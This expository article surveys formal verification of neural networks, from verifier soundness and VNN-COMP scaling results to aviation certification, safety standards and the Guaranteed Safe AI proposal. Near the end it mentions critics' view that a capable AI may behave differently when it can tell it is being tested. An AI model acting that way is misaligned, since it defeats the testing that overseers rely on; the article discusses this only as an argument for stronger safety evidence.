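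Verifying with exact fractions would solve the problem only if the running network also used exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard found no deep learning library that supports it. Szász and colleagues expect that a sound verifier will need strong assumptions about how the network runs. If the precision, rounding and order of operations are fixed and known, bound propagation that follows them exactly is sound. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the worst order, which they suspect is NP-hard to find.

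Engineers can also change the network to suit the proof. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large compared with the possible rounding error, rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the error. For controllers with only a few inputs, engineers can instead round the inputs to a grid, as Bak and Tran do, and run the network on every grid point. If they use the same hardware and software as in flight, and the results are repeatable, the proof uses the outputs that the aircraft will receive.

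## How far verification scales, 2020 to 2026

Even a sound and complete verifier can run out of time or memory before it settles a property. People usually give a network's size as its number of parameters, meaning its weights and biases, but this number is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. Ladner and colleagues report these results for α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition:

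| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Sparse networks with two inputs | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
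| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

α,β-CROWN settled every problem about VGG16, yet it did worst on networks about 1,900 times smaller.

### What makes a proof expensive

With n unstable neurons, a verifier may face up to 2ⁿ cases. Two networks that compute exactly the same function can differ greatly in this number. Suppose a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always on, so its output is simply z and needs no cases. But

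z = 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z)

computes the same number with two unstable neurons. A tool called Relusplitter makes benchmarks harder in much this way, by replacing stable neurons with unstable ones while keeping the network's function the same.

The number of unstable neurons also depends on the input set. In some of the VGG16 problems, only one pixel can vary. Each neuron in VGG16's first layer depends on a 3-by-3 patch of the photograph, so one pixel can affect at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons, and the rest keep fixed values. The affected area grows from layer to layer. In other VGG16 problems, all 150,528 input values can vary, and α,β-CROWN proved those too, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per problem.

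The operations inside the network also affect how well verification scales. The traffic-sign classifiers use an activation that outputs −1 or 1 depending on the sign of its input. A tiny change in that input can flip the output, so the bounds widen abruptly. No tool proved any property of these networks, and all 36 results in the table are counterexamples.

Transformers are harder still to bound. They split their input into tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of text, and use an operation called attention to pass information between them. For each token, attention computes a score aⱼ for every token j by multiplying two lists of numbers that both depend on the input. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

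sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + …)

and the result is an average of the tokens' contents with these weights.

A ReLU has one varying input, but attention multiplies varying quantities by each other. If both factors equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that bounds the factors separately gets −1 to 1. A verifier also loses precision if it doesn't use the fact that the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose there are three weights, with 0.4 ≤ s₁ ≤ 0.5, 0.25 ≤ s₂ ≤ 0.4 and 0.25 ≤ s₃ ≤ 0.35. These bounds alone allow s₁ and s₂ to both be 0.4. But since the weights add up to 1, s₂ can be at most 1 − 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.35, so s₁ is always larger than s₂.

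The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers because the proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. Each of the 3,072 input values may change by up to 1/255. The proposers also left out images for which simple bounds gave a proof or an attack found a counterexample, so the remaining problems are harder than average. The rows of the table are therefore not strictly comparable, though this selection of images does not explain how a network with 138 million parameters could be verified at all.

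Memory is another limit. Back-substitution stores a coefficient for each pair of neurons across the two layers it connects. For two layers of 100,000 neurons, a full table has 10 billion coefficients and takes 40 gigabytes in single precision, while the competition's largest GPU has 24 gigabytes of memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques from large-model training to spread these tables over several GPUs. This helps a verifier compute bounds for larger networks, but it does not reduce the number of cases.

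### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

Computing power alone would not have been enough, because the usual relaxations limit how tight a bound a verifier can prove. In the example network y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 gives each neuron an input of 1, so each should output 1. But the triangle around each ReLU allows outputs up to z/2 + 1 = 1.5, so y = 3 satisfies every constraint, although the true maximum is 2. No verifier that describes the two neurons separately in this way can prove an upper bound below 3, whichever lines it picks. Tightening l and u would not help, because their values, −2 and 2, are already exact.

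In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues showed that many verifiers of the time shared this limit, which they called the convex relaxation barrier. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds possible under this limit for classifiers of digits and small photographs. Even with these bounds, there was a large gap between the changes that verifiers could prove harmless and those for which attacks found counterexamples.

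Branch and bound gets past the barrier by fixing neurons as on or off, which removes their triangles, and cutting planes do so by linking several neurons in one inequality. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN now also uses cuts that it infers from branch and bound itself. For example, NeuralSAT would store the constraint that neuron 3 or neuron 8 is off as a clause, while α,β-CROWN writes it as the inequality δ₃ + δ₈ ≤ 1, where δ is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. This inequality can tighten the bounds in all the other cases. The problem is still NP-complete, so some networks will remain too hard for these methods.

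### The competition since 2020

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, began in 2020 and is the best record of progress. It has used standard formats for networks and properties since 2021. In 2024, its organisers split the benchmarks into a regular track, which includes any that at least half of the entrants vote for, and an extended track. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues dropped the bonus for speed, so a tool now earns the same points for any correct answer within the time limit. They ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks that year, and the 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

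Because the benchmarks change, scores from different years are not directly comparable, and the organisers are considering a fixed set for measuring progress. ACAS Xu gives some idea of the progress so far. In 2017, Reluplex took 4.6 days to check the first property alone. In 2026, the tools had 116 seconds per problem, and three of them solved all 186. α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds for each proof of that first property, though on much faster hardware.

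Of the 3,373 problems in the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164, or 94%. SuperSimple, which never splits into cases, settled 1,551. The difference lies mostly in the proofs:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. A simple attack may therefore be enough for an engineer who mainly wants to find errors, but proofs usually need more elaborate methods.

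The 94% figure depends on the mix of problems. Almost a third involve the small sentence classifiers, and without those the share falls to 91%. Of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN failed to settle, 77 involved vision transformers, and nearly all the rest involved other image networks.

The proposers also chose problems to suit the time limits, which the competition's rules cap at a total of six hours per benchmark. For the sentence benchmark, they drew a random sample to fit, with 20 seconds per problem. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers, they removed the images that CROWN could verify and allowed 100 seconds for each of the rest. Choosing problems to suit the time limits favours those that tools can settle quickly, whereas removing images that CROWN could verify excludes easy ones. The share of problems settled is therefore useful for comparing tools, but not for estimating how often verification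 would succeed on a network from industry. Entrants can also tune their tools to each benchmark, which an ordinary user may not know how to do.

### Time-outs on networks trained to be provable

A less selective test used the six certifiably trained image classifiers from the 2026 competition. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed this benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5%) timed out. These runs alone used almost 35 days of computing time.

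Verification timed out more than twice as often on the wider of the two CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 2/255 as on the other. Certified training had made these networks unusually easy to verify, so time-outs are likely to be more common on ordinary networks. Time-outs also hold back research on certified training, because a better network is of little practical use if proving it robust takes too long.

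For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 of the images, ranging from easy ones to some on which verification had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38, and the second-placed tool settled 33. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as either of them, but produced no proofs.

### A verifier written with an AI agent

Vibecheck, a new tool, placed second in the 2026 competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. The name refers to vibe coding, in which a person describes what a program should do and an AI system writes the code. Vibecheck combines known methods, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer solving and α-CROWN-style slopes, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new".

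Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points in the regular track, against 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, and settled 3,108 problems. It also came second in the extended track. The same two researchers were on the team behind nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh and settled 1,378 problems. However, nnenum entered only about half as many benchmarks and ran without a GPU. Vibecheck did relatively badly on traffic signs, where it found 22 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 36.

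Verifiers probably suit development by AI agents because the main algorithms are published and a developer can test new code automatically on old benchmarks, where other tools' answers and counterexamples reveal many mistakes. Vibecheck is therefore strong evidence that an AI agent can build a competitive verifier from existing ideas, but weaker evidence that it can invent better ones.

Vibecheck is not on the competition's list of tools with incorrect results. Its most informative results are on SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, the two benchmarks designed to expose false proofs. It answered all 100 SAT ReLU problems correctly. On SoundnessBench it settled 53 of 60 problems and left seven undecided, while α,β-CROWN settled 59 and got one wrong. If AI systems write more of these tools, checkable certificates will become more valuable.

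### Transformers and language models

Large language models are also transformers, and verification has made much less progress on them. Most of the work has gone into tighter bounds for attention. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extended zonotopes so that some of the noise terms can be limited jointly, for example by capping the sum of their sizes. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) bounds the products in attention with linear formulas that have adjustable parameters. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) addresses softmax, for which ordinary zonotopes remain imprecise. Adding constraints and on/off terms makes them more precise, but computing exact bounds from the result takes exponential time, so the paper uses faster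 optimisation instead.

The properties verified for language models usually concern small changes to a text. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) presents certificates of fairness and robustness for changes such as replacing words with synonyms. In September 2026, the developers of NeuralSAT proposed ZonoGPT, a set representation intended for large GPT models.

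*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies a robustness property of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. The property is that the predicted next token stays the same when each number in the input's embeddings changes by at most ε. At ε = 0.002, the paper certifies this for 40% of the inputs tested.

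The input set contains no text except the original, because an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is, by the paper's own calibration, only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The method also approximates the stack of layers with a linear formula, estimates the error from samples, and doubles that estimate for safety. A sampled estimate can still miss the worst case, so these certificates are not strict proofs, although attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model.

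Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-2's first layer do not depend on this estimate. Earlier researchers had identified two of the layer's attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights, as detectors of repeated names. For 60 sentences, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head's strongest attention stays on the same token. At ε = 0.0005, they succeeded for all 60 sentences with one head but only one sentence with the other. Heads described in the same way may therefore differ greatly in stability, though a failed proof does not establish that a head is unstable.

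Other researchers verify one piece of a model at a time. To study how a language model works inside, interpretability researchers often replace part of it with a network whose neurons are easier to label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded the difference between the original part and its substitute over a set of internal states. They did this layer by layer for five open models, from GPT-2 to one with 2 billion parameters. For one GPT-2 layer, they took the 20 labelled neurons most active on a sentence and could prove for only two or three that they would stay in the top 20 when the sentence was paraphrased, even after retraining the substitute. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

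*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a circuit, or small working part, that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. The researchers built this circuit, so the proof does not apply to the mechanism that GPT-2 learned. The proof also covers only a specified set of prompts, and the researchers report a counterexample outside that set.

Understanding how a network works can also shorten a proof about it. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny one-layer transformers trained to return the largest of several numbers. For four numbers from 0 to 63, running the network on all 16.8 million inputs is a valid but long proof. The researchers shortened it by working out how the network finds the largest number, which let them treat many inputs together. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, partly because the researchers had to bound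 many small irregularities in the weights separately and add up the results.

All of this is far from a useful guarantee about a frontier model, one of the most capable available. Some open models already had about a trillion parameters in 2025, roughly 8,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. The difference between the properties verified so far and those a developer would want to prove is even larger than the difference in size. For example, a developer might want to prove that a model never explains how to make a nerve agent. The proof would have to cover every possible conversation, including answers of many tokens in which each token becomes part of the next input. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. The proof would also need a formal definition of a forbidden answer, which nobody has written.

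### Proofs in parts

Where a property does exist, verifying the network in parts may help with its size. Suppose the first half of a network computes f₁ and the second half f₂. An engineer chooses a set M of possible values at the point where they meet and proves two smaller properties:

- For every x in X, f₁(x) lies in M.
- For every m in M, f₂(m) lies in Y.

Together, the two proofs show that the whole network's output lies in Y for every x in X. This method is called assume-guarantee reasoning because the second proof assumes what the first guarantees. The verifier needs only one half of the network in memory at a time.

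M is hard to choose. In the example network, f₁ gives a₁ and a₂, and f₂ adds them. If M lets each lie between 0 and 2, the first property is easy to prove, but the sum can reach 4, so the proof that y is below 2.5 fails. If M also requires a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, the second property is trivial, but the first is as hard to prove as the original problem. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* presents CoVeNN, which searches for suitable sets by refining them repeatedly and can use any existing verifier for the parts.

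For a language model, the sets would have to stay small through dozens of layers. Ladner and Althoff describe such a proof for an entire model as a vision, because current verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". For now, they build each layer's set from the internal states that a sample of altered inputs produces. Each layer's proof assumes that the incoming states lie in its set, but the proofs for earlier layers don't guarantee this, so an altered input outside the sample may lead to a state that none of the proofs covers.

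## What counts as safety evidence, 2020 to 2026

A proof covers one property of one network. Before an airline can fly with that network, a regulator needs an argument that connects the proof, test results and any other evidence to the safety of the whole aircraft.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out such an argument by dividing a top claim about the whole system into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The top claim applies only within the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system has to work.

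For the taxiing aircraft with the generated camera images, the top claim might be that the aircraft stays on the runway when it taxis in daylight on a dry surface. Engineers could divide it into five claims:

- In the model, the aircraft stays on the runway for every image the generator can produce. (Evidence: a proof.)
- The generator can produce every image the camera will deliver in these conditions. (Evidence: comparisons with real images.)
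- The real aircraft moves as the model predicts. (Evidence: taxi tests.)
- The network on board gives the same outputs as the network in the proof. (Evidence: an analysis of both computers' arithmetic.)
- If it gets dark or starts to rain, a monitor notices and the pilot takes over. (Evidence: tests of the monitor and the handover.)

The proof establishes the first claim for infinitely many inputs, including those nobody thought to test, but it does not support the other four. Tests with the real aircraft can expose a mistake in the model, and they provide an estimate of how often the system fails. A mutation score is evidence that the tests would probably have detected certain faults. It provides little evidence about the network itself, because a poor network can have a test set that kills every mutant.

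### How far testing can go

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5%:

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Aviation regulators set a target rate for each failure of an aircraft function according to its worst effect. The same classification determines the design assurance level (DAL), which is how rigorously engineers have to develop the equipment. For large aircraft, the formula gives these figures:

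| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| D | Minor, such as a slightly higher workload | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |

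A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need about 342 years to log three billion hours, and a single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever engineers retrain the network. At level D, by contrast, one simulator could log the required hours in about four months, provided the simulated flights resemble real ones.

For ordinary software, regulators rely on a rigorous development process rather than demanding such measurements. That process includes traceability and structural coverage, which do not work for neural networks.

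A proof can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a proof rules out failures except in conditions that make up a thousandth of all flight time. If the failure rate in those conditions is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the overall rate is below 10⁻⁹. Testers then need 3 million failure-free hours in those conditions, which a thousand simulators could run in about four months. This saving holds only if the model behind the proof is accurate and the remaining conditions are as rare as the engineers believe, so both assumptions need their own evidence.

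### Europe writes the guidance first

The European regulator EASA began by working out what a rigorous process for learned components would look like. It worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on neural networks. Their first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and produced the "W-shaped process".

Engineers traditionally draw the development of a system as a V. Requirements and design go down the left side, and tests go up the right side, each checking the requirement at the same height. Learning adds a second V in the middle. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps, which are roughly these:

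1. Derive the requirements for the learned component from those for the whole system.
2. Collect and label data, and divide it into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose the candidate networks, the measures of performance and the training software.
4. Train the candidates and pick the best one using the validation data.
5. Evaluate that network on the test data, and pass its failures on to the safety assessment.
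6. Convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. Check that the converted network has kept its performance and other properties, and that it fits the available time and memory.
8. Check independently that the data was representative and that the team used it correctly.
9. Verify the requirements from step 1.

The first project applied this process to a camera system that guides landings. The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a camera system that detects other aircraft and focused on steps 6 and 7. A guarantee established on the training computer may not hold after the conversion.

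EASA turned the process into a list of objectives in its Concept Paper, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. One objective is to show that converting the network has not harmed a chosen set of properties, and EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. It also notes that GPUs need new guidance, partly because they may not process operations in a repeatable order. The same difficulty makes a proof in exact arithmetic hard to transfer to a running network.

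For stability and robustness, the Concept Paper mainly anticipates test cases. It also calls for performance tests that cover all pairs of operating parameters. Ten parameters, such as visibility and sun angle, with five values each have 9.8 million complete combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values, and each test covers 45 of those pairs. Testing pairs keeps the number of tests manageable, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three parameters take particular values together.

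If the evidence for the learned component remains incomplete, engineers may add a monitor that switches to a traditional backup system. EASA lets this compensate for gaps in learning assurance (its term for evidence that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected), but not for gaps in the safety assessment.

### What the research projects found

In a joint project called ForMuLA, which ended in April 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace tested the usefulness of proofs on the bearing-life estimator that also serves as a competition benchmark. According to Cofer, the team checked data quality with statistical methods, verified stability, robustness and monotonicity, and assessed how well the tools scaled. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* explains that the engineers combined sound bounds on the network's outputs with a search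 for counterexamples by simulation, partly to make the analysis scale better.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help meet several of its objectives, including those on stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It also found that the tools needed to scale better and apply more widely, especially for networks with many inputs. ForMuLA therefore established formal proof as a serious candidate for certification evidence, though only for a tool used on the ground.

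From May 2022 to May 2024, a larger project, MLEAP, studied practical methods for the hardest objectives. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis carried it out. They worked on speech recognition for air traffic control, damage detection in photographs of aircraft, and the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

*MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues) reports that no single method or tool could establish whether a dataset was complete and representative. All gave vague information that an expert had to interpret. Some theoretical measures of how well a network should generalise correlated negatively with how well it actually generalised. These findings matter for proofs too, because an assurance case needs data to show that the verified input set matches the conditions in service.

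### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the European Union's AI Act and set general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or work alongside them. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The comment period for the first proposal closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments or the second proposal in September.

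In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments were open until 12 August.

Under Issue 02, EASA will initially reject any application whose learned component includes items at level A or B, the levels for the most critical functions. For air traffic control and other ground systems, which have their own scales, it excludes software assurance levels 1 and 2 and assurance levels 1 to 3. Engineers also may not assign a lower level to an item inside the learned component on the grounds that the rest of the system protects it. EASA attributes the exclusion to its limited experience and the lack of accepted methods for some objectives at the highest levels. It plans to revisit the limit as experience grows.

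### The American route, and a cruise-level adviser

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has so far handled learned components one project at a time. A company that wants to use an unfamiliar technology agrees with the FAA on suitable evidence, and they record the agreement in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi and colleagues contrast this "applications-first" strategy with EASA's "standards-first" one. EASA also handles early applications individually, based on its Concept Paper, so the two strategies differ less in practice than these labels suggest.

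Collins Aerospace tried the American route with a program that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D, which is why Collins chose it as a trial. The company described the network, its operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The FAA accepted this kind of evidence in an approved issue paper. The evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues list does not include a formal proof, and the testing arithmetic suggests that level D did not require one.

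The FAA has also described what it wants to know about a trained network:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
- how large an error to expect in use
- how much statistical confidence the results deserve
- how much the output changes when the input changes slightly
- whether the data covers all valid inputs

A verifier can directly answer the question about small changes. It can also help answer the question about behaviour inside the operational design domain, if engineers can define that domain as a set of inputs. The other questions require data.

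Cofer, an engineer at Collins, suggests starting with low-criticality uses, such as the cruise-level adviser, or with low-complexity networks, which could be allowed even at level A. Such a simple network would have only a few well-defined numerical inputs, and engineers would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, conventional mathematics or extremely dense test data. EASA's initial limit rules out this second option because it depends on criticality alone. Cofer's suggestion fits the technical evidence better, because proofs work best on small networks with few inputs. EASA's caution is easier to defend on other grounds, as verifiers have produced false proofs and no regulator has long experience of relying on proofs.

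The FAA is studying level A. In July 2026 it published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a technical report that presents research and does not approve the system. The report uses an approach called Overarching Properties, in which engineers argue that the intended behaviour is right, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system is harmless.

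### A joint standard, still in draft

Aircraft cross borders, so manufacturers want one standard that European and US regulators both accept. EUROCAE and SAE International, two bodies that write aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write one. Its draft is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first edition to supervised learning from labelled examples, with weights that stay fixed in service, up to DAL C. The committee had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. For ground systems, the draft includes software assurance level 2 and assurance level 3, which goes beyond EASA's initial limit. Reinforcement learning, which produces many learned controllers, is left for a later edition.

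The first SAE ballot, in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The target has since moved to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which lists ED-324 as a draft. Supporting reports, including one on reinforcement learning, should follow in June 2027.

Publishing the draft will not settle every question. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that it emphasises how engineers develop a network over how the finished network performs. This concern is relevant to the value of proofs, which are evidence about the finished network and hold regardless of how it was trained.

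### Standards beyond aviation

Testing alone is also not enough for cars. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers in the United States. They used the same formula as for aircraft, with a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

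ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as glare obscuring a camera's view. Manufacturers have to support the safety of an AI component with an assurance argument, which can include a proof.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of a neural network over a bounded set of inputs, including how stable its output is and which outputs it can reach. The standard does not set a pass mark, so engineers still have to decide which inputs matter and how stable the output must be.

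AMLAS, a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, explains how to build an assurance case. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training, verifying the network and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a template for the part of the argument that the evidence supports. For verification, the university's guidance lets engineers choose a test-based or a formal approach.

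The same university also publishes *Verification of the learned model*, by Khlaaf and Ryan, two specialists in safety-critical software. They point out that formal methods traditionally assume that engineers can determine what a system does from how they design and build it. This assumption does not hold for machine learning systems as a whole.

None of these documents appears to require mutation testing of learned components. To judge whether verification is complete, EASA checks whether it covers the requirements and operating conditions, not whether it detects planted faults. The nearest equivalent is in ISO 26262, which mentions code mutations as one way to inject faults into ordinary software. Regulators have little basis for setting a minimum mutation score, because the evidence that mutants of networks resemble real faults is weak. A manufacturer could still include a mutation score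 in an assurance case to support the claim that its tests are sensitive to faults.

### Mutants as a check on the properties

Mutation could also test whether the set of properties being proved is strong enough. If a network with a serious planted fault still satisfies every property, the properties are too weak to rule out that fault. Hana Chockler, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi developed this idea in 2001 for verifying hardware designs.

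One example is the network y = b − max(0, b − a), which computes the minimum of a and b. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

| Network | 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 | y ≤ a and y ≤ b | y ≥ a or y ≥ b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | proved | proved | proved |
| Neuron blocked: y = b | proved | refuted | proved |
| Neuron inverted: y = b − max(0, a − b) | refuted | refuted | refuted |
| Weight on a removed: y = 0 | proved | proved | refuted |

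The range property alone kills one of the three mutants. Adding the second property kills another, but the network that always returns 0 survives, so the specification is still incomplete. The third property kills that network. Together, the three properties allow only the correct answer, because y cannot be larger than either input and cannot be smaller than both.

The same check reveals a large gap in the original ACAS Xu properties. A mutant that swaps the scores for left and right turns would make the aircraft turn the wrong way. Only properties 5, 8 and 9 of the ten distinguish left from right, and Katz and colleagues checked each of these on a single network. The swap would therefore not change any result for at least 42 of the 45 networks. Comparing the networks with the table they replaced would expose the swap almost immediately.

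A surviving mutant does not always mean that a property is missing. Slightly different weights may give an equally good network, which should pass. Engineers have to decide which survivors are dangerous, much as programmers have to pick out equivalent mutants. Each mutant also needs its own verification run, which is practical for ACAS Xu, where most proofs now take seconds, but not for networks on which the verifier often times out.

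### Proofs for general AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of evidence to general-purpose AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including any uncertainty about those effects. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that the probability of a violation stays below a stated limit. Christian Szegedy, who first reported adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex, are among the co-authors.

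Critics of relying on tests argue that a highly capable system will meet situations no tester tried, and may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. They add that a single failure could be catastrophic, leaving no chance to learn from accidents. Society already demands quantitative safety arguments for aircraft and nuclear power stations, and these critics see no reason to accept less for AI.

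The framework also allows the use of networks too large to verify, provided the verifier can check what they produce instead of analysing their weights. For example, a large network could design a small controller for a power grid and write a proof that the controller is safe. Engineers would then need to trust only the proof checker, the specification and the model of the grid. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to a programme based on this approach and directed by Dalrymple.

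Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in his August 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that a proof is about symbols, so its guarantees hold in the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. For the gravest threats, no adequate model exists. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require predicting its effects in human bodies in more detail than anyone can. Better models would also need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can collect. Dickson does not expect AI to remove these obstacles soon, because they come from a lack of knowledge about the world, not a lack of skill at finding proofs. Physical inspections would also have to continue, because a certificate cannot show that the machine in front of an inspector is the one described in the proof, or that nobody has since tampered with it.

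Supporters of the framework answer that a model can be incomplete as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, a proof can cover every disturbance to a controller up to a limit, with a monitor to catch larger ones. They also suggest starting with software, chips and industrial plants, where engineers already have good models.

This is a good answer for a power grid, but it is hard to apply to a general assistant. A cautious model of everything people might do with an assistant's advice would have to include so many outcomes that the verifier would reject nearly every reply, and a monitor might detect the harm only after it had happened.
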